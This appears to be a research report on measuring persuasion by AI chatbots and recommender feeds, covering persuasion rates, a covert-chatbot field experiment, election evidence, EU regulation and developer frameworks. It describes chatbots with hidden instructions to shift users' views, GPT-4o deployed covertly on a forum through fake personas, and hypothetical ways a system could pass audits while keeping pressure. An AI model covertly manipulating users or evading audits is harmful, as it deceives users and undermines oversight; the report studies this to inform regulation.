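In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's example, a campaign mails reminders to vote, and turnout is 1 percentage point higher in the treatment group than in the control group. Only 10% of the treatment group received a reminder, and 80% of people would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is 100 × 0.01/0.1 × 1/0.2 = 50%. This means that half of the recipients who would not have voted otherwise did vote, although the overall difference in turnout looks small.

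The adjustment can make very different results look alike, as with three studies of partisan news.

| News source | Change in vote share (percentage points) | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, US presidential election, 2000 | 0.4 | 11.6% |
| NTV, Russian parliamentary election, 1999 | 2.2 | 10.2% |
| *Washington Post*, Virginia governor's election, 2005 | 11.2 | 20.0% |

The changes in vote share differ by a factor of 28, but the persuasion rates differ only by a factor of two, because the studies varied so much in how many people the news reached. The *Washington Post* figure is the least certain. It comes from a survey after an experiment with free subscriptions, and the subscriptions had no consistent effect on most of the outcomes the researchers measured.

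The persuasion rate alone doesn't measure total pressure, because it deliberately excludes reach. The total is the persuasion rate multiplied by the share of people reached and the share left to persuade. In the mailing example, 50% × 10% × 20% gives the original 1% of the population. Leaving out the last factor would give 5%, which is too high because most of the people who received a reminder were already going to vote.

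The rate also depends on an estimate of reach, which is sometimes close to a guess. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric that assigns blame, calculated a persuasion rate for donations of 0.94%, assuming the rhetoric reached everyone it could have reached. If it reached only a tenth of them, the rate would be about 9.45%. The measured difference in donations is the same in both cases, so a researcher can have a usable estimate of the total even when the persuasion rate is uncertain by a factor of ten.

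Jun and Lee (2018) raised a more basic objection in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*: the formula gives a true percentage of people only under restrictive conditions, and the usual approximation can exceed 100%. If the reminders in the example had raised turnout by 3 points instead of 1, the formula would give 150%. This could happen if the reminders went mainly to people who rarely vote, because the formula assumes that people who got a reminder were otherwise as likely to vote as everyone else.

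Jun and Lee recommend reporting a range instead. In the original example, their method shows that the rate for the whole population could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, assuming that no one in the control group got a reminder and that reminders never put anyone off voting. The range is so wide because nobody knows how the 90% who received nothing would have responded. The abstract of the published version of *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* adds that the common measure often overstates the true rate. An auditor who applies a persuasion rate from a small, unusual audience to a whole country could therefore greatly exaggerate the total.

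### The cost of persuading a voter

Chen and colleagues combined exposure and effect to estimate what a campaign would pay per voter persuaded, using either a chatbot or an ordinary video advertisement. In their experiment on in-state tuition, a three-minute video of a teacher persuaded people about as well as the chatbot did. For the estimate, they used the effect that remained roughly five weeks later, which was about 5 points for each.

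Campaign practitioners told the researchers that an unskippable YouTube advertisement costs about $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents a view. The researchers assumed that outside a survey, where nobody has to watch closely, the video would have only 1% of its measured effect, or 0.05 percentage points. Dividing $0.05 by 0.0005 gives about $100 per persuaded voter.

For the chatbot, they calculated the cost of getting people into a conversation by three routes and assumed that each conversation would have the full 5-point effect. The costs include about 5 cents per conversation to run the model.

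| How people came to the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Payment through Prolific, a site that recruits survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms without payment | $3.68 | $74 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because the estimate assumes that just 1% of the video's effect would remain in real use. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much would remain, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers chose the lowest answer because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. They applied no discount to the chatbot. The next table shows the comparison with other discounts.

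| Share of the survey effect that remains | Advertisement, cost per voter | Chatbot, cost per voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement 1%, chatbot 100% (published estimate) | $100 | $48–74 |
| Advertisement 14%, chatbot 100% | $7 | $48–74 |
| Both 14% | $7 | $341–526 |
| Both 1% | $100 | $4,780–7,360 |

If both effects are discounted equally, the advertisement is 48 to 74 times cheaper than the chatbot. If the chatbot keeps its full effect, it is cheaper only if the advertisement keeps less than about 2% of its own.

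Some difference in the discounts is reasonable, because a viewer can ignore an advertisement, while someone typing replies to a chatbot is paying at least some attention. But 100% is generous. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and concluded that their survey participants were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than the people from Meta. The $53 estimate also counts conversations even if the user made only one statement. Requiring at least two raises the estimate to about $73.

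The price used for the advertisement biases the comparison in the same direction. Google's own figures were $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, which would cut the cost per voter to between $5 and $16 even with the 1% discount. The researchers call the calculation a bounding exercise and acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effectiveness. It is most useful as a worst-case estimate of the danger from chatbots in early 2025. Newer models may persuade more people per conversation, but a better model does not by itself get people to start one.

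Cost per voter also differs from total pressure. Prolific was the cheapest route, but it had only about 110,000 active users in the US, enough for 5,500 extra votes. A month of YouTube advertisements could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes. If the paid Meta advertisement reached 130 million adults and they responded like the first 8,253, it would start 1.1 million conversations and win 57,000 votes. Chen and colleagues suspect that this estimate is too high, because people may respond more readily to a university's advertisement than to a campaign's. All these "votes" are changes in support for a policy, since the experiment did not measure how anyone voted.

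### Objections to a single number

Some statisticians oppose combining separate indicators. The OECD handbook describes a long dispute between "aggregators", who value a bottom line because it attracts press and political attention, and "non-aggregators", who consider the weights arbitrary. An effect model partly avoids this criticism, because it estimates the number of people whose minds change and experiments can supply the effects. But it still involves the value judgment that every changed mind counts the same.

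That judgment treats true and false claims alike. A campaign that persuades 15,000 people to get a useful vaccine has the same total as one that frightens 15,000 people out of getting it. Better measurement of persuasion would not distinguish the two, so someone has to check the claims separately. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, as in the levers study, inaccurate claims showed no sign of persuading people better than accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

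A total that counted only flagged falsehoods would have left out nearly all of the pressure from the vaccine stories on Facebook.

The total also counts a trivial change the same as a dangerous one. An app that persuades 15,000 people to switch toothpaste scores 150 times as high as an app that persuades 100 people with diabetes to stop taking insulin. Weighting each change by the harm it does would correct this, but the auditor would have to decide how many toothpaste switches equal one person stopping insulin, which would reopen the dispute over weights.

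Pushes in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. If a feed moves 10,000 people toward a party and another 10,000 away from it, the net change is zero, even though 20,000 people now think differently. An auditor can avoid this by calculating the total for each group before adding the groups' totals together.

These objections are good reasons not to publish the total alone. It can appear beside the effect per person, the effect on the most exposed group and the accuracy of the claims. For the two invented systems, suppose fact-checkers found that 55% of A's claims and 95% of B's were accurate.

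| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected changes of mind | 800 | 15,000 |
| Effect per person reached | 8 points | 0.05 points |
| Effect on the most exposed group | 8 points (everyone had one conversation) | 0.23 points (2 million people with 20 exposures each) |
| Accurate claims | 55% | 95% |

An election regulator would probably investigate B first, because 15,000 votes can decide a close race. A consumer protection agency might start with A, which is 160 times as likely to change the mind of any one person it reaches and gets far more of its facts wrong. Both agencies would start with B if they saw only the totals, but might start with A if they saw only the index.

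An auditor should define the most exposed group in advance, perhaps as the 1% of users with the most exposures. Otherwise, a company could pick whichever group looked best. The accuracy figure will miss claims that are true but misleading. None of the four measures can show how serious the change of mind is, so the report must also state what the system is persuading people to do.

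## Does the estimate predict what happens in ordinary use?

An effect model's accuracy depends on the effects that go into it, and most of those come from surveys in which researchers pay people to give a message their attention. Velez and colleagues tested how well such results carry over to ordinary use by comparing a covert chatbot over eight weeks with a single open conversation on the same subject, using people from the same sample. The covert chatbot had about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation.

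### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The researchers built their own chatbot service and emailed invitations to nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 people, fewer than one in a thousand of those invited, enrolled and had about four weeks to get used to the service before the experiment began in August 2026. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of a universal basic income. The other 1,738 used the same chatbot without those instructions, and 632 of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

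The hidden instructions allowed the chatbot to bring up basic income only when a conversation had already turned to a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation, and only once per conversation, in a sentence or two. A second AI model checked these remarks, and the service deleted closing paragraphs in which the remarks seemed forced.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to everyday concerns. Money and work came up in 4.5% of conversations on the service, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the covert group, and after five weeks a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had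 seen at least one mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

The final survey asked three questions about basic income. The covert chatbot moved answers toward its side by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect was statistically significant on the preregistered one-sided test, but its 95% confidence interval just includes zero.

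Seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect and no sign of one building up. But they are weak evidence about repetition, because most of the covert group had nothing to react to for the first five weeks and each survey included only one question on the subject.

### How much of the gap does low exposure explain?

The exposure correction described earlier raises the effect from 0.034 standard deviations to 0.068 per person who heard the chatbot argue its side. Dividing instead by the 60% who saw any mention of basic income gives about 0.057.

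| Influence | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Covert chatbot, averaged over everyone assigned to it | 0.034 | 0.000 to 0.069 |
| Covert chatbot, per person who saw any mention | 0.057 | 0.000 to 0.115 |
| Covert chatbot, per person who heard its side argued | 0.068 | 0.000 to 0.136 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.305 to 0.412 |

After either correction, the open conversation still had five or six times the effect of the covert chatbot. Low exposure therefore explains at most a factor of about two of the difference. Even at the top of the confidence interval, hearing the covert argument had less than 40% of the effect of the open conversation.

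An auditor who multiplied the effect of the open conversation by the share of people exposed would have predicted 0.36 × 0.60, or about 0.22 standard deviations. That is more than six times the effect the researchers found. Even with the correct exposure figure, the auditor would have used too large an effect per exposure, because a passing remark is a different message from a conversation devoted to the subject.

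### Why a passing remark did so little

In a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people, both models used on the service substantially changed views on basic income in a single conversation. DeepSeek V3.2 shifted views by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82.

Hidden instructions can also work when people are already discussing the subject. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk with the chatbot about social media. For half of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 after three weeks and no longer detectable at nine. The researchers had not registered this test in advance, and people may hold their views on social media more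 or less firmly than their views on basic income. Still, the result suggests that the covert chatbot's weak effect was not due to secrecy.

The content of the remarks is a more likely cause. They were short, and some contained almost no argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 2.2 conversations per person but clearly argued its side in only a little more than half of those conversations. When it had to oppose the policy, it often acknowledged the benefits before expressing doubt. Its effect was smaller when it argued against basic income (0.022) than when it argued in favor (0.057), although the open conversation showed the opposite pattern.

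Timing also made the comparison uneven. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation right after it ended, whereas some participants had seen the covert remarks weeks before the final survey. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation with an opening to bring up basic income within 24 hours of the survey. Among them, seeing the covert argument had an estimated effect of 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. The estimate for openings in the previous week was 0.087. This pattern fits the rapid fading in earlier studies, but people who discuss the economy the day before a survey may differ from those who don't.

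Velez and colleagues used people's conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot to make its remarks. The third with the most predicted openings heard the chatbot's side in 1.87 conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, yet the chatbot had no detectably greater effect on them. This rules out a steep rise in the effect over the first one or two conversations, but it doesn't show what would happen over twenty.

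The result also comes from one topic and an unusual group of users. The researchers paid people $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, which probably created more openings for persuasion than ordinary use would. The participants were more politically engaged than other voters, and they knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. Velez and colleagues expect an even smaller effect on a divisive issue or in a prominent election.

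### One percentage point across millions of users

On a yes-or-no version of one survey question, the covert chatbot shifted support by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. Distinguishing a true effect of 1 point from zero would take roughly 37,000 respondents, more than 14 times as many as completed the final survey.

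Across 100 million users, a shift of 1 point would mean a million changed minds. The confidence interval would range from 1.6 million people moving in the opposite direction to 3.7 million moving in the intended direction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a covert chatbot of this kind is much less persuasive than an open one, but poor evidence about whether its total effect would be large or negligible.

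The figure of a million also needs adjusting, because the chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed. A company with a political aim would push everyone the same way, and many users would already agree. In this sample, 40% of people began opposed to basic income or neutral. If only they could be won over, and the effect on them was 1 point, a campaign for basic income would gain about 400,000 supporters among 100 million users. This could still matter in an election, because the gap between two candidates changes by 2 points when 1% of voters switch from one to the other.

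Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that chatbots pose to democracies. They argue that a company would have to persuade more openly to have a large effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to annoy users. Even with their restrained chatbot, people in the covert group were more likely to say that the service seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. These differences were small, at 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, and people did not use the service detectably less during the experiment. But the researchers were paying participants to use it, so the experiment couldn't show how many dissatisfied customers would leave.

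The same results also support a more worrying reading. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could also train a model to persuade, which had a large effect in the levers study. It could also slant the sources the chatbot finds, or keep trying to influence users for years instead of weeks. Velez and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities and say that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. The two readings differ mainly on whether a company could make the influence stronger without users noticing. The social media test somewhat supports the more worrying reading, but only for subjects that people discuss with a chatbot at some length.

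### Campaigns and nudges outside the laboratory

Researchers found similar gaps between experiments and ordinary life long before chatbots. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns with nine new ones. Its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in a general election is zero.

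Kalla and Broockman found persuasion in two rare circumstances. One was when a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. The other was when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but that effect faded. Their summary of the research (2017) describes how Working America ran early experiments to find persuadable voters. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition. The average effect can therefore be zero even when a campaign can persuade some groups, which is another reason to calculate the total separately for each group.

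Persuading people is harder in a general election than on basic income, because most voters already know which party they prefer and rival campaigns are contacting them too. The finding is therefore no reason to expect zero effect on opinions about a new policy or an unfamiliar product.

Nudges also have smaller effects at scale. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with every eligible trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioral science to public services. A typical trial tested a reminder or a simpler letter.

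| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | About 505,000 | More than 23 million |
| Median number of people who received each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average rise in take-up | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

Much of this gap reflects which trials were published. With 484 people per nudge, the typical journal trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. A nudge with a true effect of 1 or 2 points would reach statistical significance only when chance exaggerated it, and researchers and journals tend to leave nonsignificant results unpublished. In the 2022 *Econometrica* version, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to this selection, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges; for example, academics more often dealt with people in person.

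Nudges in the nudge units' trials had 16% of the average effect in the journals, and the covert chatbot had 9% of the effect of an open conversation. These gaps have different causes, so the percentages are not two estimates of a single discount that applies to any laboratory result. Selective publication cannot explain the chatbot gap, because Velez and colleagues measured both effects in one experiment and reported both. An auditor who starts from a small published study should correct for selection. If the starting point is a very large experiment, such as the levers study, the auditor should worry more about whether people will receive the message and how much of it.

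Expert judgment is an uncertain substitute for a field test. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the nudge units' results, the median forecast was 4 points, almost three times the true average. People who worked with nudges were much closer, with a median of 1.95 points. The experts whom Chen and colleagues consulted also disagreed widely about how much of a video advertisement's effect would persist outside a survey.

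### The debate over missing effects

In the autumn of 2026, several writers asked why AI persuasion looked so strong in experiments and so weak elsewhere. They were responding partly to *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had posted in June. In its experiments, AI out-argued champion debaters and raised more money than professional fundraisers.

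In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon expects these obstacles to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether it serves good or bad ends.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the US midterm elections and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of the spending, yet Democrats did about four points better in key races than polls had predicted. Some campaigns also used chatbots to text voters. One reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli calls persuasion experiments "easy-mode persuasion", because participants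 have agreed to listen and may not hold their views strongly.

The texting figures are the most useful part of this evidence because they show that the low reply rate limited the influence. If a campaign texted a million voters and 1.7% replied, it would have 17,000 conversations. Even if each conversation raised support by 10 percentage points, about as much as in the strongest experiments, the campaign would gain 1,700 supporters. That is 0.17% of the people it texted, too small a change for an ordinary poll to detect. The experiments could therefore be right about the effect of a conversation even if that effect isn't visible in election results.

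The evidence from advertising is weaker. The striking laboratory results come from conversations, so they may not apply to AI-generated advertisements. Polls can miss by four points for many reasons, and a party can lose badly even if its advertisements won it a few votes. To measure the advertisements' effect, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and didn't see them.

Tadepalli also points to influence operations that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI can report only the operations it discovers, and those it misses may be more competent.

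In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) tries to weigh evidence from experiments against evidence from ordinary use. Linch defines persuasion broadly enough to include deception, building relationships and shaping what a society takes for granted, and by that definition places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader. The experiments alone would suggest a higher rating, but Linch gives more weight to how little influence is visible outside them.

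Linch also warns that experiments may underestimate what the models can do, because ethical rules limit how researchers use them. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments written by GPT-4o in the style of a Reddit debate forum, the model scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich later used GPT-4o covertly on the forum itself, through accounts that posed as a rape victim and a trauma counselor, among others. There it ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds.

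One percentile is based on contractors' ratings of arguments and the other on forum users changing their minds, so comparing them can't show how much the lies helped. People also post on that forum to have their views challenged, so the accounts easily got attention. The case supports Linch's warning that models may persuade better when nobody restrains them, but it doesn't show that they can reach people who aren't interested.

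Other effects may be hard to see because people don't know they were influenced. In the coin-flip experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues, few of the experts mentioned the agent that had swayed them. The experts had brought the agent into the decision themselves, so unlike the basic income chatbot, it didn't have to find a chance to influence them. Elections may be a poor place to look for this kind of influence. According to figures from Anthropic that Velez and colleagues cite, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

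Tadepalli's search deliberately excluded another kind of influence, a platform's control over what its users see. In the seven-week experiment on X, switching to the algorithmic feed had more than three times the average effect of the covert chatbot (0.12 standard deviations compared with 0.034), although the two studies measured different attitudes. The feed showed users political posts whenever they opened the app, without their having to raise a subject first.

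## What do laws and company tests count, and where can pressure go unseen?

A feed influences people mainly through what it shows and how often, and a chatbot mainly through what it writes. Regulators and AI developers have rules for both, but no rule measures the combined pressure from tone, authority, personalization, frequency and reach. Each rule covers only some of these, so a system could comply while pushing hard in ways the rule doesn't cover.

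### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that distort people's behavior through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also prohibits exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

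Tone therefore counts if it is manipulative, authority if it is false (for example, a chatbot posing as a doctor), and personalization if it exploits a vulnerability. Frequency and reach count only through the harm they cause. If a chatbot's false urgency cost a million people €2 each, they would lose €2 million in total, but no one would lose much. The ban covers harm to groups, so a court would have to decide whether many trivial losses add up to a significant one.

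Researchers can't ethically test whether a system crosses this line. Akbulut and colleagues measured milder outcomes because causing participants significant harm would be indefensible. They also say that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, which a test of individual harm would miss.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to covering total persuasive pressure. The voluntary code asks developers of the most capable models to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Its definition covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. It gives particular weight to conversations with several turns and to influence that people can't reasonably detect. The definition explicitly includes reach and personalization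 but only partly covers frequency, because ten turns in one conversation are not the same as ten conversations. The code also leaves developers considerable freedom to choose their tests and decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Risk assessments and data under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so reach determines which companies must meet them. Article 34 requires these companies to assess how their services, including their recommender systems, contribute to risks such as harm to health or elections, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Recommender systems control personalization and frequency, so a thorough assessment would cover three of the five levers: reach, personalization and frequency.

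TikTok's 2025 assessment mentions repetition but does not measure it. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that TikTok recognizes a risk from "Concentrated Content", or similar videos that break no rule but may harm people who watch many of them. The company rates this risk together with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, as one broad category with medium-high risk before safeguards and medium risk after them. Outsiders can't tell from these ratings how much the recommender system contributes.

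TikTok's main safeguard spaces out similar videos, but the company cites the removal of videos that broke its rules as evidence that the remaining risk is medium. Isola points out that the safeguard works on videos that TikTok permits, so removal figures can't show whether someone still gets a fifth sad video in a row. The company also reports how many people adopted its user tools, which doesn't show whether the tools changed what those people saw.

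Outsiders need data to check such claims. Large platforms must keep a public archive of advertisements that includes how many people each one reached and the main criteria for targeting them. The archive doesn't have to show how often each person saw an advertisement, so the requirement covers reach and personalization but not frequency. Vetted researchers can also request nonpublic data to study systemic risks. According to EU Reporter (2025), the European Commission had issued preliminary findings against four platforms over researchers' access to data by October 2025.

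### The TikTok case on addictive design

The Commission opened a formal investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and issued preliminary findings on addictive design on February 6, 2026. *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a European Parliament research service briefing, describes this as the first enforcement action aimed at a platform's harmful architecture rather than at illegal content, data protection or competition. A month after the preliminary findings, a US jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design.

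The findings cover four features together: infinite scroll, videos that play automatically, push notifications and a highly personalized recommender system. The first three mainly increase the number of exposures, while the recommender system tailors each one to the viewer. The pressure here is to keep watching, whatever the videos are about, so their tone and authority do not contribute to it.

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission criticizes TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, including how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also considers TikTok's screen-time tools easy to dismiss and thinks its parental controls require too much time and skill from parents. It suggests disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks and changing the recommender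 system.

Usage figures like these are better evidence than a count of features, because they record what people do. But they don't show how much of that use is due to the design. A teenager may open TikTok at 2 a.m. simply because they can't sleep. To measure the design's effect, TikTok could give a random group a version without infinite scroll or automatic play and compare their night-time use with everyone else's. Removing one feature at a time could miss the features' combined effect, since a person who stops scrolling may come back when a notification arrives.

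Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that a TikTok spokesperson called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

In July 2026 the Commission added to the case by sending TikTok preliminary findings on the safety of minors' accounts, according to IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. On November 6 it issued preliminary findings on repeated exposure. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image.

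These findings are preliminary. According to IT-Online, TikTok can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission has to consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of as much as $186 billion in 2025, and 6% of that would be about $11 billion.

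### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces applies only to online platforms and excludes practices already covered by consumer or data protection law. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11 to close this gap, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions on the proposal, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final version entered into force.

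The proposal covers four of the levers. It would ban all traders from using deceptive or manipulative interfaces, including some uses of tone, such as false low-stock warnings. Influencers would have to disclose payment, so that an advertisement couldn't gain authority by appearing to be a friend's honest opinion. For personalization, it would restrict advertising and pricing based on profiles of minors. For frequency, it would blacklist nagging pop-ups and let users switch off features likely to encourage compulsive use, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*. Reach wouldn't affect whether a practice was unfair, but the Commission could act directly against widespread infringements.

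*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". A design that keeps someone scrolling for another hour could therefore be unfair even if that person buys nothing. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that this proposal and the separate KIDS Act proposal are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

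Before the proposal appeared, Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies argued that existing law already covers these harms, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, a commentary from the Brussels think tank EPC. The exclusions in the DSA weaken that argument. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), by contrast, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much to users, and the Commission's own findings on TikTok support this objection. If people dismiss screen-time reminders, many may never look for an off switch, so a company could comply while almost everyone kept the compulsive features on.

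The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the proposal could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer losses, including the value of lost time. But the proposal is narrower than the option the assessment preferred. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), that option included a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, which the proposal's published article on advertising omits.

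### Developers' thresholds

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets capability levels at which a model would need stronger safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if, over the course of its interactions with people, it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, making severe additional harm reasonably likely. Google concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this level. Akbulut and colleagues later published detailed results for the same model.

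The threshold concerns harm on a severe scale, but the experiment measured the effect of one conversation on each participant. To compare the two, DeepMind has to assume how many people will use the model, how often, and for what. If a model rarely changes people's minds but has a billion conversations, whether it passes could depend on those assumptions. A published estimate of the number of people affected would let outsiders check the assumptions.

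Until April 2025, OpenAI treated persuasion as one of four risks in its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it tests new models for severe harm. The framework now tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement risks. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

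There is a reasonable case for this change, because how much a model persuades depends heavily on who deploys it and whom they reach, which a test before release can't measure. Investigators of an actual influence operation can at least see how far it spread. But OpenAI also requires a tracked risk to be severe, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Slow pressure on many people fits those criteria poorly, because each change may be small and reversible while the total is large. Investigations of misuse also won't find pressure that comes from ordinary use of the product.

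In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning. It also warns that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This warning covers more than manipulation, since honest arguments can also push a whole population in one direction, much as they swayed the experts in Anthropic's coin-flip experiment. But the constitution is guidance for a model's behavior and sets no limit that an auditor could measure, such as how much influence on how many people would be too much.

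The next table shows where each lever enters these rules and tests.

| Rule or test | Tone | Authority | Personalization | Frequency | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | If manipulative | If deceptive | If it exploits a vulnerability | Only through harm | Only through harm |
| Code of Practice | Persuasion and deception | Persuasion and deception | Targeting | Turns in a conversation | Large populations |
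| DSA risk assessments | Not separately | Not separately | Recommender systems | Repeated recommendations | 45 million users |
| TikTok findings on addictive design | No | No | Recommender system | Scrolling, automatic play, notifications | Not separately |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposal) | Deceptive designs | Hidden advertising | Profiling | Nagging and compulsive use | Only for enforcement |
| Experiment by Akbulut and colleagues | Manipulative cues | Attacks on other sources | Replies to what people type | One conversation | No |
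| OpenAI's tracked risks since April 2025 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's constitution | Manipulative appeals | Honesty | Exploiting weaknesses | Compulsive engagement | Influence on many people, without a limit |

### Moving pressure from tone to frequency

The gaps in these rules suggest several ways a system could pass a test while putting heavy pressure on people. The examples below are hypothetical unless a source describes a real case. A company wouldn't have to intend any of them, because software that maximizes sales could find the gaps by trial and error.

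Suppose a shopping app sends each user one urgent notification a week, which raises the share who buy something by 1 percentage point. After an audit of its language, the company writes a politer version that adds only 0.6 points. It also sends three a week instead of one. If each repeat adds half as much as the one before, the total is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.15, or 1.05 points. The audit would record a large improvement in tone, although the pressure had slightly increased. (This assumes that the repeats don't annoy people.)

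An independent exposure log would reveal the change by recording how many notifications each person received and opened. An outside auditor would check the log against volunteers' phones. This puts privacy at risk, because a list of everything someone has seen can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a political opinion. The platform could keep the detailed log for a short time and give the auditor only totals, such as the number of people who received one, five or twenty messages. That protects users better, but the auditor then has to trust the company's totals or inspect a random sample of the records.

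### Splitting a campaign among accounts

A campaign could also stay under a frequency limit by dividing its messages among several accounts. If ten accounts each send a person two posts a week, that person receives twenty, but no account exceeds a weekly limit of three. Companies could split services in the same way. Three apps with 20 million EU users each, and no users in common, would together reach 60 million people, but each app would fall below the DSA's threshold of 45 million.

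The remedy is to count by person and sponsor instead of by account. Doing this for the whole population would mean linking people's accounts and devices, the kind of tracking that privacy law tries to limit. A panel of volunteers is less intrusive. If 1% of a random panel of 5,000 people received at least twenty posts a week from the same campaign, the auditor could estimate that between about 0.7% and 1.3% of the population did. Like donated feeds, the panel could be unrepresentative, and it would miss any account whose sponsor the auditor couldn't identify.

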